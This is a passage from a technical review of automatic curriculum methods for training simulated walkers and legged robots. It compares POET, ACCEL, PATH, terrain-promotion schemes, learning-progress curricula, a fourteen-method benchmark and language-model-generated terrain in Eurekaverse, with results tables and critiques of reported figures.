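This made it harder to measure how different two courses are, which POET has to do. It could calculate the distance between two sets of five numbers, but there is no obvious distance between two networks. Wang and colleagues compared courses by how they rank the walkers. Every past and present walker tries each course, and POET converts the scores into ranks spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. If three walkers score 250, 120 and 60 on one course and 240, 150 and 70 on another, the ranks match and the distance is zero, however different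 the ground looks. If the order is reversed, the distance is √2 ≈ 1.41. A course counts as new if it ranks the walkers differently.

With the new terrain, the count was still rising after 60,000 iterations, though a little more slowly in the second half. A run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Direct training mostly failed to solve courses from the middle and end of these runs, as did gradually raising the ground from flat to its final shape. POET's algorithm had also changed, with a test for transfers that was stricter and needed less computation, but the researchers attribute the original version's stall to how it described the courses.

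### One walker for every course

In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder and colleagues instead aimed to train one walker that could handle any course. They used ACCEL, which replays and edits high-scoring levels. ACCEL needs no transfer step because a single network practises on every course.

The experiments used all eight numbers and started from the easy settings in the table above. Each edit raised or lowered one randomly chosen number by the listed amount. ACCEL made three edits to a course at a time. Training lasted 30,000 policy updates, about two billion steps, with ten runs per method.

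One of the baselines, ALP-GMM, came from work on this same walker. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*. It tracks learning progress by estimating where in the space of courses the walker's return has been changing most, up or down. It then describes those regions with a Gaussian mixture model and draws most new courses from them.

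The tests were Hardcore and four kinds of course with a single type of obstacle: stairs of height 2, pits of width 5, stumps of height 2, and ground of roughness 5. These are the average returns:

| Training method | Hardcore | Stairs | Pits | Stumps | Rough ground | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | −47 | −27 | −68 | −76 | −5 | −45 |
| Hostile generator | −44 | −3 | −79 | −65 | −1 | −38 |
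| Domain randomization | 24 | 23 | 11 | −5 | 52 | 21 |
| ALP-GMM | 30 | 22 | 99 | −22 | 45 | 35 |
| Robust replay | 83 | 48 | 46 | 8 | 127 | 62 |
| ACCEL, random start | 163 | 59 | 50 | 45 | 212 | 106 |
| ACCEL, easy start | 236 | 92 | 133 | 189 | 249 | 180 |

Parker-Holder and colleagues summarize ACCEL's result as close to 75% of the maximum return of 300, almost three times the figure for replay. The 75% is probably an average over the middle half of the results, which leaves out the worst runs. The plain averages in the table are 60% for ACCEL and 21% for replay, also a ratio of almost three.

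ACCEL's score of 236 on Hardcore is about as good as the 239 that the same learning algorithm reached after training on Hardcore alone for a billion steps. The four single-obstacle tests all lie inside the space the generator could search, so they show how much of that space the walker had mastered.

Every learner could walk on flat ground, and those trained with domain randomization, replay or ALP-GMM scored at least 260 there. They scored near zero on the other tests, which fits the researchers' explanation that they had learned to avoid falling instead of moving forward. Training on impassable courses encourages this. If no walker can cross a pit, the best policy is to stop at its edge, so a learner that trains mostly on such courses is rewarded most for stopping, which makes it fail on passable ones.

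ALP-GMM had worked well when a course had two parameters, one of them obstacle height, but with eight it did worse than replay. Its estimates depend on having tried similar courses before, and similar courses quickly become scarce as parameters are added. If each parameter is divided into five intervals, two parameters give 25 regions and eight give 390,625. *Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning* (2023) describes a variant that, in three runs, reached performance similar to ALP-GMM's with less training.

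### Easy starts matter more than in mazes

In the mazes, ACCEL did almost as well starting from random levels as from empty rooms. On the walker, it did much worse starting from random courses than from easy ones. Editing random courses raised the average return from 62 with replay alone to 106, and starting from easy courses raised it further to 180, so most of the gain came from the easy start.

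The likely reason is how rarely a random draw is easy. Suppose the program draws both ends of each range uniformly and takes the larger as the top. The chance that a course stays below all three of POET's thresholds, on stumps, pits and roughness, is

$$0.48^2 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.45 \approx 0.04$$

Random mazes are easy far more often than random obstacle courses. Editing is also a slow way to make a hard course easier. ACCEL randomly changes the eight numbers that define a course, and lowering the tallest stump from 4 to 0.4 takes 18 edits to one of those numbers, all in the same direction. Researchers have since studied easy starts for four-legged robots too.

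### Comparing ACCEL with POET

For a closer comparison with POET, Parker-Holder and colleagues repeated the experiment with POET's five numbers and 50,000 updates. The table shows the share of courses solved, again over ten runs. "Extreme" courses meet all three of POET's thresholds, and the program draws a new extreme course for each attempt.

| Test | Robust replay | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
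| Stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Pits | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Stairs (not in training) | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| Hardcore | 21% | 20% | 65% |
| Extreme | 1% | 2% | 12% |

ACCEL performed best on every test except pits, where ALP-GMM was within the margin of error of ACCEL. None of the walkers had encountered stairs before, and even those trained with ACCEL rarely managed them.

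The table omits POET, which Parker-Holder and colleagues did not run because it takes too much computation. Its 20 specialists would probably do badly on tests that change the course at every attempt. The team tested ACCEL's walkers on six of the hardest courses that POET had solved, reading the settings off its published charts. Average success was between 0 and 3% on five courses and 12% on the sixth. This comparison favours POET, whose walkers only had to solve one seed of each course, while ACCEL's faced a new seed every time.

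The researchers also report that extremely challenging courses made up a growing share of ACCEL's store, and contrast this with POET, which reached that category only with transfers. But POET's figures count courses that a walker had solved, while ACCEL stores a course for its score, whether or not the walker can finish it. Difficult courses are also easy to generate, since under the assumption used above, 27% of random draws of the five numbers are extremely challenging. The 12% success rate on new extreme courses is better evidence than the growing share.

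The claim about computing cost needs correcting too. The paper puts ACCEL's share of POET's simulation steps at less than 0.05% in its introduction and less than 0.5% in its results. POET's own settings decide between them. A run had 25,200 iterations, with up to 20 courses, 512 altered networks per course and at most 2,000 steps per attempt:

$$25{,}200 \times 20 \times 512 \times 2{,}000 \approx 5.2 \times 10^{11}$$

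ACCEL's 2.07 billion steps are 0.4% of POET's total without transfers. Transfers could have added up to 3.7 × 10¹¹ steps to that total, which would lower the share to 0.23%, while attempts that ended early would raise it. For the share to be 0.05%, POET would have needed over four trillion steps, more than four times the maximum for one run. The 0.5% figure is therefore about right, although the five-number runs were longer than the run that figure describes.

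ACCEL used fewer training steps than POET and less hardware, but training was still slow. POET ran for about ten days on 256 processor cores. Liu and Chen report that ACCEL needed about 160 hours on one graphics processor for 20,000 updates. At that speed, 30,000 updates would also take about ten days.

### Making courses harder one step at a time

Unlike ACCEL, Liu and Chen's own method, PATH, uses the fact that raising any of the eight numbers generally makes a course harder. They treat the space of courses as a graph in which each link leads from a course to a slightly harder one.

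PATH follows many random routes through this graph at once, all starting from easy courses. When the walker averages at least 150 points on a course, the route moves on to a harder neighbour. If the walker hasn't managed that after 20 tries, PATH abandons the route and starts a new one. After 200 routes have ended, which took about 8,000 updates, PATH instead samples courses in proportion to their positive value loss. Each time the walker passes a course, PATH adds harder neighbours of that course.

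Liu and Chen trained each method for 20,000 updates in five runs, with the same eight numbers and the same tests:

| Training method | Hardcore | Stairs | Pits | Stumps | Rough ground | Random courses solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 32 | 38 | 22 | −20 | 67 | 1% |
| Replay | 82 | 44 | 38 | 20 | 124 | 2% |
| ACCEL | 184 | 54 | 39 | 93 | 231 | 4% |
| PATH | 241 | 178 | 230 | 239 | 267 | 11% |

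PATH averages 231 over the five tests, or 77% of the 300-point maximum, and ACCEL averages 120, or 40%. In their summary, Liu and Chen report about 90% for PATH and below 60% for ACCEL, partly because they count a return of −100 as 0%. On that scale, a walker that stands still for the whole attempt scores 25%.

The last column shows results on 1,000 courses drawn at random from the whole space, most of which the trained walkers could not solve. When Liu and Chen lowered the obstacle limits, for example to pits of at most 6 and stumps of at most 3, PATH solved 54.5% of the courses and ACCEL solved 27.7%.

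PATH made its early progress without the regret estimate. Its first phase uses no scores, only random routes and a pass mark, and a version that kept to this phase learned quickly before levelling off. A version that used scores from the beginning learned more slowly at first but later overtook it. The pass mark also helped. When PATH gave every course 20 tries regardless of the result, the average return over six tests, including flat ground, fell from 246 to 217.

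PATH needs someone to specify which direction of change makes an environment harder. Liu and Chen tested how much it depends on this by replacing some of the walker's moves to a harder neighbouring course with moves to a random one. After 10,000 updates, the average return was 198 with no random moves, 168 with 30% and 139 with 50%, compared with 142 for ACCEL. The harder direction is obvious for stumps and pits, and for mazes Liu and Chen used the number of blocks. Moving a control point on a race track has no such direction, so a designer would first need another measure of difficulty.

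## Terrain curricula for four-legged robots

The two-legged walker exists only in a two-dimensional simulator, but engineers who train four-legged robots need controllers that also work on real ground. They have developed their own methods for matching terrain to a robot's ability. Most of these use simpler signals than regret, such as how far the robot walked or how quickly its reward is rising. In October 2026, a benchmark compared two of these methods with replay, ACCEL and PAIRED on the same simulated robots.

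### Keeping the terrain at medium difficulty

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. The controller uses joint readings and an inertial sensor, with no camera or laser scanner. Training it directly by reinforcement learning failed, so the researchers first trained a teacher network that gets the exact terrain heights and friction at each foot from the simulator. They then trained a student network to imitate the teacher from two seconds of the robot's sensor readings.

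The terrain adapted to the learner in both stages. The simulator builds hills, fields of square blocks and staircases, each from two or three parameters, such as a staircase's step width (10 to 50 cm) and step height (2 to 20 cm). Lee and colleagues measured each terrain's traversability, the share of time steps in which the robot moves in the commanded direction faster than 0.2 m/s, about a third of its top speed. They wanted terrain with a traversability between 0.5 and 0.9.

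To find such terrain, they used a particle filter, an algorithm that represents a distribution by a few samples, called particles. Here each particle is one setting of the terrain parameters, and each terrain type has ten particles.

1. The simulator builds terrain from every particle, and the robot makes six attempts on each per policy update. The learner trains on all of them.
2. After ten updates, the algorithm calculates for each particle the share of attempts with a traversability between 0.5 and 0.9. Dividing by the sum over all particles gives the particle's weight.
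3. It draws ten new particles from the old ones, with the weights as probabilities.
4. It moves each number in a particle to a neighbouring value with probability 0.8. Occasionally it brings back a setting from earlier in training, so that the learner does not forget it.

Suppose there are only three particles, staircases with steps of 5, 10 and 15 cm, and 0%, 60% and 20% of the attempts on them, respectively, fall within the band. The weights are 0, 0.75 and 0.25, so the next staircases will mostly have steps of about 10 cm. Once the robot climbs those easily, their weight drops and the particles move towards higher steps.

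Lee and colleagues took the idea of excluding terrain that is too easy or too hard from POET, but they trained one robot policy for all terrain instead of a population of specialists. They measured how well the robot walked instead of its reward, because the reward adds up many terms with no natural scale. Like ACCEL's edits, their random moves between neighbouring settings assume that similar settings give similarly difficult terrain. Their method favours easier terrain than learnability, p(1 − p), does. Learnability gives the same score to success rates of 30% and 70%, whereas their particle filter would keep a terrain with a traversability of 0.7 and drop one with 0.3.

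In simulation, teachers trained on uniformly random terrain succeeded much less often on hills, steps and stairs than those trained with the particle filter, and their reward levelled off sooner. Lee and colleagues explain that random terrain is often too hard for the current policy, which falls early and so has little experience to learn from. On staircases, the particle filter began with wide, shallow steps and later added narrower ones.

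The real robot walked through mud, snow, rubble and thick vegetation, although the simulator had only rigid ground. It climbed a 16.8 cm step indoors. At an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency, two robots completed four one-hour missions without a controller failure. These field results reflect the whole system, including the two-stage training, and only the simulated comparison isolates the contribution of the terrain curriculum.

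### Moving the robots instead of the terrain

A particle filter needs new terrain repeatedly, which became a problem when simulators began to run thousands of robots at once on a single graphics processor, because all the robots share one ground surface that is hard to change during training. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) built all the terrain in advance and moved the robots around on it.

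Their ground consists of square tiles with sides of 8 meters. There are five types of terrain: flat ground, slopes, random roughness, scattered obstacles and stairs. Tiles of increasing difficulty form rows, with slopes going from 0 to 25 degrees and steps and obstacles from 5 to 20 cm. Each robot starts in the middle of a tile with a random speed and direction to follow. After each attempt, a promotion scheme borrowed from computer games decides where it goes next:

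- A robot that walks off the edge of its tile moves to a harder row.
- A robot that covers less than half the distance its commanded speed requires moves to an easier row.
- A robot that completes the hardest row goes to a random row, which keeps easier terrain in the training mix.

An attempt lasts up to 20 seconds, so a robot commanded to walk at 0.3 m/s should cover 6 meters. It moves up to harder terrain if it reaches the nearest edge, 4 meters away, and down to easier terrain if it covers less than half the required distance, or 3 meters. Otherwise it stays at the same level. At 0.75 m/s, half the required distance is 7.5 meters, so a robot that fails to reach the edge always moves down. Below 0.2 m/s, a robot cannot reach the edge in time however well it follows the command, so promotion depends partly on the commanded speed and not just on skill.

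Rudin and colleagues' training on uneven ground took less than 20 minutes, compared with 12 hours for Lee and colleagues' teacher. After 500 policy updates the robots could cross slopes and walk down stairs, and after 1,000 they had reached the hardest row of every terrain type. Unlike Lee and colleagues' controller, the policy receives 108 measurements of the height of the surrounding ground. Rudin and colleagues also ran the trained policies on a real ANYmal. They argue that their scheme needs no tuning and almost no computation, because the positions of thousands of robots already show what the policy can do. PAIRED has to train a generator network to get this information.

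The promotion scheme has since become standard in training legged robots. Particle filters are still in use, but *High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (2025) reports that a particle filter over terrain settings needed so much memory that it was hard to apply directly. *Learning Perceptive Platform Adaptive Locomotion Controllers for Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) uses a particle filter to choose which robot body to train with. Each body gets its own adaptive terrain, because a larger robot with stronger motors may be able to climb steeper ground.

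### Learning progress when nobody knows the order

The promotion scheme needs someone to arrange the terrain from easy to hard. That is simple for the height of a step. Li, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it is much less clear whether walking slowly on stairs is harder than running on gravel. Their method, LP-ACRL, uses learning progress instead of an order of difficulty. It divides the training tasks into cells, each combining a terrain type, a terrain difficulty and a range of commanded speeds. The progress on cell ζ at stage j is the change in its average reward R since the previous stage:

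$$\text{LP}_j(\zeta) = R_j(\zeta) - R_{j-1}(\zeta)$$

The probability of training on that cell in the next stage is

$$c_{j+1}(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\text{LP}_j(\zeta)/\beta}}{\sum_{\zeta'} e^{\text{LP}_j(\zeta')/\beta}}$$

The constant β sets how strongly the method favours cells where progress is fast. If the average reward rises by 2 in one cell, stays the same in a second and falls by 1 in a third, their probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4% with β = 1, and 63%, 23% and 14% with β = 2. If progress stops everywhere, all cells become equally likely and the method becomes domain randomization.

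Li and colleagues first tested it in simulation on flat ground, with commanded speeds from 0 to 4 m/s divided into eight ranges. Their error measure combines accuracy and falls. If a robot falls at step k of an attempt with K steps, and its average speed error before the fall is ε, its score is

$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = \frac{\varepsilon k + (K - k)}{K}$$

Every step after a fall therefore counts as an error of 100%. A robot that has a 10% error until it falls 60% of the way through scores 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.46.

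LP-ACRL had the lowest error in most speed ranges. It began with slow walking, moved to faster speeds as the learner improved, and returned to slower ones when progress at the top speeds stalled. Uniform sampling wasted attempts on speeds at which the robot always fell. A hand-made schedule that gradually raised the speed limit worked until it reached high speeds, after which performance at lower speeds also got worse. Prioritized level replay did poorly because its value-prediction errors differed little between speeds, so small amounts of noise changed which speeds it chose.

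ALP-GMM, the learning-progress method tested on the two-legged walker, counts losses in performance as well as improvements, so that the learner returns to skills it is forgetting. When Li and colleagues tested a similar baseline, it spent too much time on easy speeds where the reward was only fluctuating. Still, learning progress worked better here than in earlier domains. One likely reason is that the method could measure each of the eight speed ranges often, whereas ALP-GMM had to estimate progress across an eight-dimensional space of courses.

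LP-ACRL also did best on six terrain types at speeds up to 1 m/s. Li and colleagues then trained a single policy on a much larger set of tasks and transferred it to a real ANYmal D. The robot reached 3.0 m/s on flat ground and 2.5 m/s on stairs, slopes and gravel, and could turn at up to 3.0 radians (about 170 degrees) per second. They believe this is the highest speed achieved with this robot on rough terrain. The comparisons with other curricula took place in simulation, so the tests on the real robot show that the policy transfers but not how much the curriculum contributed to its speed.

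### Eight numbers, five robots, fourteen curricula

Each of these curricula came with its own robot, tasks and baselines, and so did predictive safety curricula, which use a safety critic, a network that estimates the risk of failure. Nobody had compared them with the regret-based methods on three-dimensional legged robots. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas did so, in simulation, with the benchmark they describe in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*

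A level in the benchmark consists of eight terrain parameters and a random seed. The robot starts on a small flat disc, and the slope and stairs rise or fall outwards from it in every direction, so the difficulty doesn't depend on which way the robot walks. The benchmark scales the terrain to each robot's size.

Gilewicz and colleagues vary difficulty by shrinking a terrain towards flat ground:

$$\theta_d = \theta_{\text{flat}} + d\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{flat}})$$

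Here θ is the list of eight numbers and d is the difficulty, from 0 to 1. The flat setting sets every height, slope and gap to zero, and sets widths and spacings to the middle of their ranges, since they make no difference on flat ground. A terrain with stairs 4 cm high at d = 1 has stairs 1 cm high at d = 0.25.

| Terrain number | Full range (d = 1) | Range at d = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Height of smooth bumps | 0 to 10 cm | 0 to 2.5 cm |
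| Spacing of smooth bumps | 20 to 100 cm | 50 to 70 cm |
| Slope | −20° to +18° | −5° to +4.5° |
| Stair height | −8 to +5 cm | −2 to +1.25 cm |
| Stair width | 15 to 60 cm | 32 to 43 cm |
| Gap width | 0 to 6 cm | 0 to 1.5 cm |
| Block height | 0 to 6 cm | 0 to 1.5 cm |
| Block size | 15 to 60 cm | 32 to 43 cm |

The five robots are Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and W01-TEK, a robot from Wrocław University of Science and Technology whose legs contain closed loops of linked bars. The policy is blind, as in Lee and colleagues' work. Only the value function, which the final policy does not use, receives a 5 × 5 grid of terrain heights, so that scores based on its predictions can distinguish between terrains. An attempt succeeds if the robot doesn't fall and finishes at least 1 meter times its size factor from where it started. Attempts last 6 seconds, or 15.6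 for Spot.

All fourteen curricula train the same kind of learner and differ only in which terrain they give it:

- Three versions of domain randomization use the full range, only easy terrain (d = 0.1), or a random difficulty between 0 and 1 for each terrain.
- One curriculum adapts the promotion scheme. Each of 256 groups of 32 robots keeps one random terrain for the whole run and trains on it at difficulties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The group moves up when at least half its robots succeed, and down when they cover on average less than half the commanded distance.
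- Two versions of robust replay choose among full-range terrains, scored by positive value loss or by learnability.
- Four versions of ACCEL start from easy terrain and edit two of the eight numbers at a time. One of them also makes edited terrain more extreme, another does this and scores by learnability, and a third scores by learning progress.
- Four versions of PAIRED comprise the original, the two with behavior cloning from the race-track experiments, and the evolutionary variant, which replaces the trained generator with ACCEL's edits.

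The benchmark has five runs for each curriculum on each robot, or 350 in total, which took 306 hours of processor time on high-end graphics chips. Each run lasted 300 million steps for W01-TEK and a billion for the other robots.

The tests use 2,048 random terrains at d = 0.25, the same terrains at d = 0.5, and another 2,048 at full difficulty. A held-out test adds seven regular kinds of terrain that no method trains on as distinct types: stairs up and down, slopes up and down, trenches, waves and random blocks. Some of these lie outside the training range, with upward stairs as high as 8 cm and trenches as wide as 20 cm. Others, such as low stairs with nothing else on them, are simple terrains that the eight numbers can already describe.

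### Results

Each cell gives the success rate in per cent, first on random terrain at d = 0.25 and then on held-out terrain. The last column counts how often a method was in the top group, meaning it had the best average or was not significantly below it. There are 20 top groups, one for each robot on each of the four tests.

| Curriculum | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot | Top groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
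| Random, full range | 84.5 / 52.5 | 34.9 / 30.2 | 20.0 / 20.4 | 20.9 / 22.3 | 14.9 / 9.9 | 0 |
| Random, easy | 90.2 / 55.4 | 61.6 / 38.6 | 33.2 / 23.8 | 59.5 / 28.3 | 14.1 / 8.0 | 4 |
| Random, mixed difficulty | 89.9 / 58.5 | 61.2 / 42.5 | 25.9 / 27.4 | 36.4 / 34.2 | 16.2 / 11.8 | 7 |
| Promotion scheme | 87.7 / 58.9 | 62.3 / 45.8 | 34.1 / 27.7 | 60.1 / 42.8 | 16.5 / 11.9 | 13 |
| Robust replay | 86.9 / 55.1 | 45.9 / 38.3 | 23.7 / 24.1 | 33.5 / 37.0 | 14.3 / 10.2 | 0 |
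| Robust replay, learnability | 86.3 / 55.9 | 45.1 / 40.5 | 22.0 / 24.8 | 31.1 / 45.2 | 17.0 / 15.4 | 5 |
| ACCEL | 90.5 / 57.5 | 53.7 / 45.1 | 27.8 / 33.4 | 54.7 / 38.3 | 17.4 / 17.1 | 11 |
| ACCEL, growing edits | 91.2 / 59.0 | 49.4 / 42.2 | 24.7 / 25.8 | 51.1 / 41.6 | 16.6 / 13.8 | 5 |
| ACCEL, growing edits, learnability | 83.8 / 54.8 | 57.0 / 41.4 | 19.0 / 22.8 | 59.9 / 37.2 | 17.3 / 14.7 | 4 |
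| ACCEL, learning progress | 89.9 / 55.3 | 64.0 / 40.4 | 28.0 / 23.0 | 59.0 / 30.1 | 14.8 / 9.0 | 7 |
| PAIRED | 81.7 / 50.4 | 28.9 / 37.3 | 11.3 / 10.0 | 23.0 / 27.1 | 17.6 / 14.9 | 1 |
| PAIRED, one-way cloning | 80.5 / 49.5 | 29.5 / 37.2 | 10.0 / 7.8 | 24.0 / 26.7 | 17.1 / 14.7 | 0 |
| PAIRED, two-way cloning | 70.3 / 39.9 | 24.6 / 21.1 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 27.4 / 35.2 | 17.9 / 23.2 | 7 |
| PAIRED, evolutionary | 89.2 / 58.4 | 33.3 / 40.7 | 26.3 / 29.6 | 25.4 / 32.2 | 17.1 / 21.0 | 5 |

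On Go1, Go2 and Barkour, the curriculum that did best on random terrain did not do best on held-out terrain.

### Easy terrain against regret

On Go1, training on randomly drawn easy terrain helped more than using estimated regret to choose terrain. Domain randomization had a success rate of 34.9% at d = 0.25. Robust replay, which chooses among the same random terrains, raised this to 45.9%. Drawing easy terrain at random, without scoring or storing any, raised it to 61.6%. On Barkour, the three rates were 20.9%, 33.5% and 59.5%.

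Training on easy terrain helped even on the hardest terrain. At full difficulty, Go1 policies trained on exactly that distribution succeeded in 3.9% of attempts, compared with 13.2% for policies that had never trained above d = 0.1 and 19.1% for those from the promotion scheme. This fits Lee and colleagues' explanation that a policy early in training falls too soon on hard terrain to learn much from it.

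Staying on easy terrain hurts generalization, however. On Go1's random terrain, easy randomization and the promotion scheme nearly tie, with success rates of 61.6% and 62.3%, but on held-out terrain the promotion scheme leads by 7.2 points on Go1 and 14.5 points on Barkour. The tie on Go1 is partly a ceiling effect. The commands include turning, so a robot that follows them perfectly may walk in a curve and finish too close to its starting point to succeed. Gilewicz and colleagues calculate that perfect command-following would succeed only about 70% of the time on Go1, which leaves little room above 62%.

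On Go1's held-out terrain, training on a mixture of difficulties without adapting to the learner scored 42.5%, compared with 38.6% for easy terrain alone and 45.8% for the promotion scheme. The mixture nearly matched the promotion scheme on W01-TEK but was almost nine points behind it on Barkour. Adapting the difficulty to the learner therefore seems to improve results beyond what variety alone achieves, though how much depends on the robot.

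ACCEL provides the best evidence for using regret. It starts from the same easy terrain as easy randomization, then edits and replays terrain according to positive value loss. It beat easy randomization on held-out terrain by 2 to 10 points on all five robots, but did worse on random terrain at d = 0.25 on Go1, Go2 and Barkour. The edits seem to have moved training towards harder terrain, giving the robots less practice on mild terrain but improving their results elsewhere. ACCEL also did well on the two-legged walker, but on the four-legged robots the promotion scheme, which needs no regret estimate, did at least as well overall.

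Three of the curricula share an easy start and the same edits and differ mainly in how they score terrain. On Go1 they gave very different results:

| Score for edited terrain | Random terrain, d = 0.25 | Held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Positive value loss | 53.7% | 45.1% |
| Learning progress | 64.0% | 40.4% |
| PAIRED's gap between two learners | 33.3% | 40.7% |

Starting on easy terrain is thus not enough if the score favors unsuitable terrain. Learning progress gives results close to those of easy randomization on four of the five robots, on both kinds of terrain. Perhaps training with this score stayed close to the easy terrain it started on. A newly edited terrain scores zero on its first visit, however useful it might be, and a terrain drops to the bottom of the list if the reward on it has fallen since the last visit.

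Gilewicz and colleagues measured success on the hardest quarter of the terrains at d = 0.25. Robust replay was in no top group there either, although its theory concerns the largest regret and so suggests that it should do well on the worst levels. On Go1 it scored 41.1%, against 27.4% for full-range randomization, 60.4% for easy randomization and 60.9% for the promotion scheme. To find the hardest quarter, the researchers ranked terrains on one set of attempts and measured success on another, because using the same attempts for both would have selected terrains on which the robot was merely unlucky.

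### PAIRED and its repairs

PAIRED did worse than robust replay on random terrain for every robot except Spot, even though its generator produces all eight terrain parameters at once and so avoids the problem it had in mazes of working out which of many placements produced the regret. One-way cloning, in which the protagonist imitates the antagonist, changed success at d = 0.25 by at most 1.3 points on any robot.

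Two-way cloning, which gave the best results on race tracks, was inconsistent across the robots. On Go2 it had a 0.2% success rate and did badly even on flat ground. On Go1 it could not reliably get past even the smallest obstacle of any kind. Yet on Spot it scored highest on all four tests, with 23.2% on held-out terrain compared with 14.9% for plain PAIRED. The learners may have nothing useful to copy from each other when neither can walk yet, but that would not explain the Spot results. The race-track researchers had also tuned the cloning, whereas the benchmark uses one cloning strength for all five robots.

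### How firm the rankings are

The top groups are a loose measure. A method enters one unless a statistical test shows that it is worse than the best, so highly variable results can help it. On W01-TEK's random terrain, two-way cloning made the top group with an average of 70.3% and a standard deviation of 26.4 points, while easy randomization missed it with an average of 90.2% and a standard deviation of 0.7. Gilewicz and colleagues also did not correct for the number of tests. The 20 groups involve 260 comparisons with the best method, so at their 5% threshold about 13 would appear significant by chance even if all the methods were equally good.

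The main result also holds when each robot's results are rescaled so that the worst method scores 0 and the best scores 1, and the middle half of the runs is averaged. On this measure, the promotion scheme scored 0.92 on random terrain and 0.89 on held-out terrain. ACCEL scored 0.87 on both, easy randomization scored 0.92 and 0.57, and full-range randomization scored 0.32 and 0.33.

Results varied most on Go2, because some runs never learned to walk. On Go1 and Barkour, policies were still improving when training stopped, so longer runs could change how the methods rank. Replay methods might gain the most, since they used a fifth to a quarter of their steps to score terrain without training on it. On Go1, for example, ACCEL trained on 786 million of its billion steps.

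The benchmark also alters two of the robotics methods. The original promotion scheme moves each robot separately through ordered types of terrain, but the benchmark moves groups of 32 robots through shrunken copies of a random terrain. It also replaces LP-ACRL, which samples from a fixed set of tasks, with a learning-progress version of ACCEL. The benchmark's fourteen methods do not include Lee and colleagues' particle filter.

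The terrain limits what the comparison can show. Spot's success rates at d = 0.25 all lie between 14.1% and 17.9%, so the choice of curriculum hardly mattered. Spot walks on flat ground about as well as its commands allow, but it fails on blocks only 2 cm high under every curriculum. No method got Go2 or Spot across a gap of any width, perhaps because a blind robot can detect a gap only by stepping into it.

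Gilewicz and colleagues set the ranges of the eight numbers on W01-TEK so that random terrain would be neither trivial nor mostly impossible. At full difficulty, the best method solved 43.5% of terrains on W01-TEK, 19.1% on Go1 and at most 5% on the other three robots. On random terrain, domain randomization over the full range was 7 points behind the best method on W01-TEK, 29 on Go1 and 39 on Barkour. Domain randomization's poor record is therefore partly due to ranges that suit one robot. With a narrower range for Barkour, random terrain would be much more like the easy terrain that worked so well.

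## Terrain written as code, built from tiles or taken from maps

*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* describes each terrain with eight numbers, which set one slope, one stair height and one gap width for the whole patch. Rubble is less regular, with slabs at different angles, holes of different widths and loose edges, often within a single stride.

The simplification works fairly well for blind walking. Lee and colleagues' robot crossed mud, snow and rubble after training on equally simple terrain. Simple terrain works less well for climbing and jumping, because the robot has to choose a movement that suits the exact shape of the obstacle.

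*Parkour in the wild* (Rudin, He and colleagues, 2025) trained nine controllers on one type of terrain each, such as boxes, gaps, beams or stepping stones, and then one network to imitate them all. In simulation, this network succeeded in 73 to 99% of attempts on the nine familiar types but in only 14.9% on 3D scans of rubble and collapsed buildings from rescue training sites. After reinforcement learning on the nine types and a set of other scans, its success rate on the unseen scans was 94.9%. Some of that gain came from the extra reinforcement learning, which also improved results on the familiar types.

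The arrangement of terrain features also mattered. The improved controller succeeded at least 98% of the time at climbing down from platforms and at crossing stepping stones, but only 54.4% of the time when it had to climb down onto stepping stones. Making that combination 3% of the training samples raised that rate to 92.4%.

Simulators also usually store terrain as a height map, a grid with one height per point, which cannot represent a tunnel or a low beam. A height map doesn't describe water or soft sand either. *GenTe* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) added separate forces to the simulation for these.

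*Adaptive Diffusion Terrain Generator for Autonomous Uneven Terrain Navigation* (2024) describes a trade-off between preset terrain types, which are easy to control but may lack variety, and generative models, which produce realistic terrain that is hard to match to a robot's ability. The systems below are meant to add variety while keeping that control.

### Eurekaverse: a program for each obstacle course

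GenTe stays close to preset terrain types. A language model reads a description or a picture and calls ready-made terrain functions, and the resulting terrain was used only to test a simulated two-legged robot. *Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents Eurekaverse, a system for four-legged parkour in which the language model writes the terrain functions itself. Unlike the model-written websites, its terrain also changes as the learner improves.

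1. GPT-4o receives a description of the task, the robot's dimensions and one example program. It writes new programs, each of which turns a difficulty between 0 and 1 into a course 12 meters long and 4 meters wide, with eight goals for the robot to reach in order.
2. Eight copies of the controller train in parallel, each on ten programs. A version of the promotion scheme moves the simulated robots between ten difficulties of each course.
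3. All eight copies attempt every course generated so far. Most of the next round's copies start from the best one, and the rest start from the runner-up.
4. GPT-4o receives the programs that trained the best copy, with statistics on how it did, and writes variations. If the robot reached over 80% of the goals, the instructions ask for a harder course. Below 20% they ask for an easier one, and in between for different obstacles of the same difficulty.

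The process runs for five rounds. In the example program, the gap between platforms is 0.1 + 0.7d meters at difficulty d, so it grows from 10 cm to 80 cm. The largest gap is longer than the robot, which measures 64.5 cm.

The signal is a set of averages for each course, including reward, goals reached and missteps near edges. To exclude impossible courses, the system runs each program and rejects it if any point is 3 meters high or more, or if the height between goals differs by at least 0.8 meters (twice the robot's standing height). More than half the programs passed. The check covers only height, so a course with a 2-meter gap between level platforms would pass. It would waste some training until the copies that trained on it lost the comparison in step 3, or until GPT-4o simplified it.

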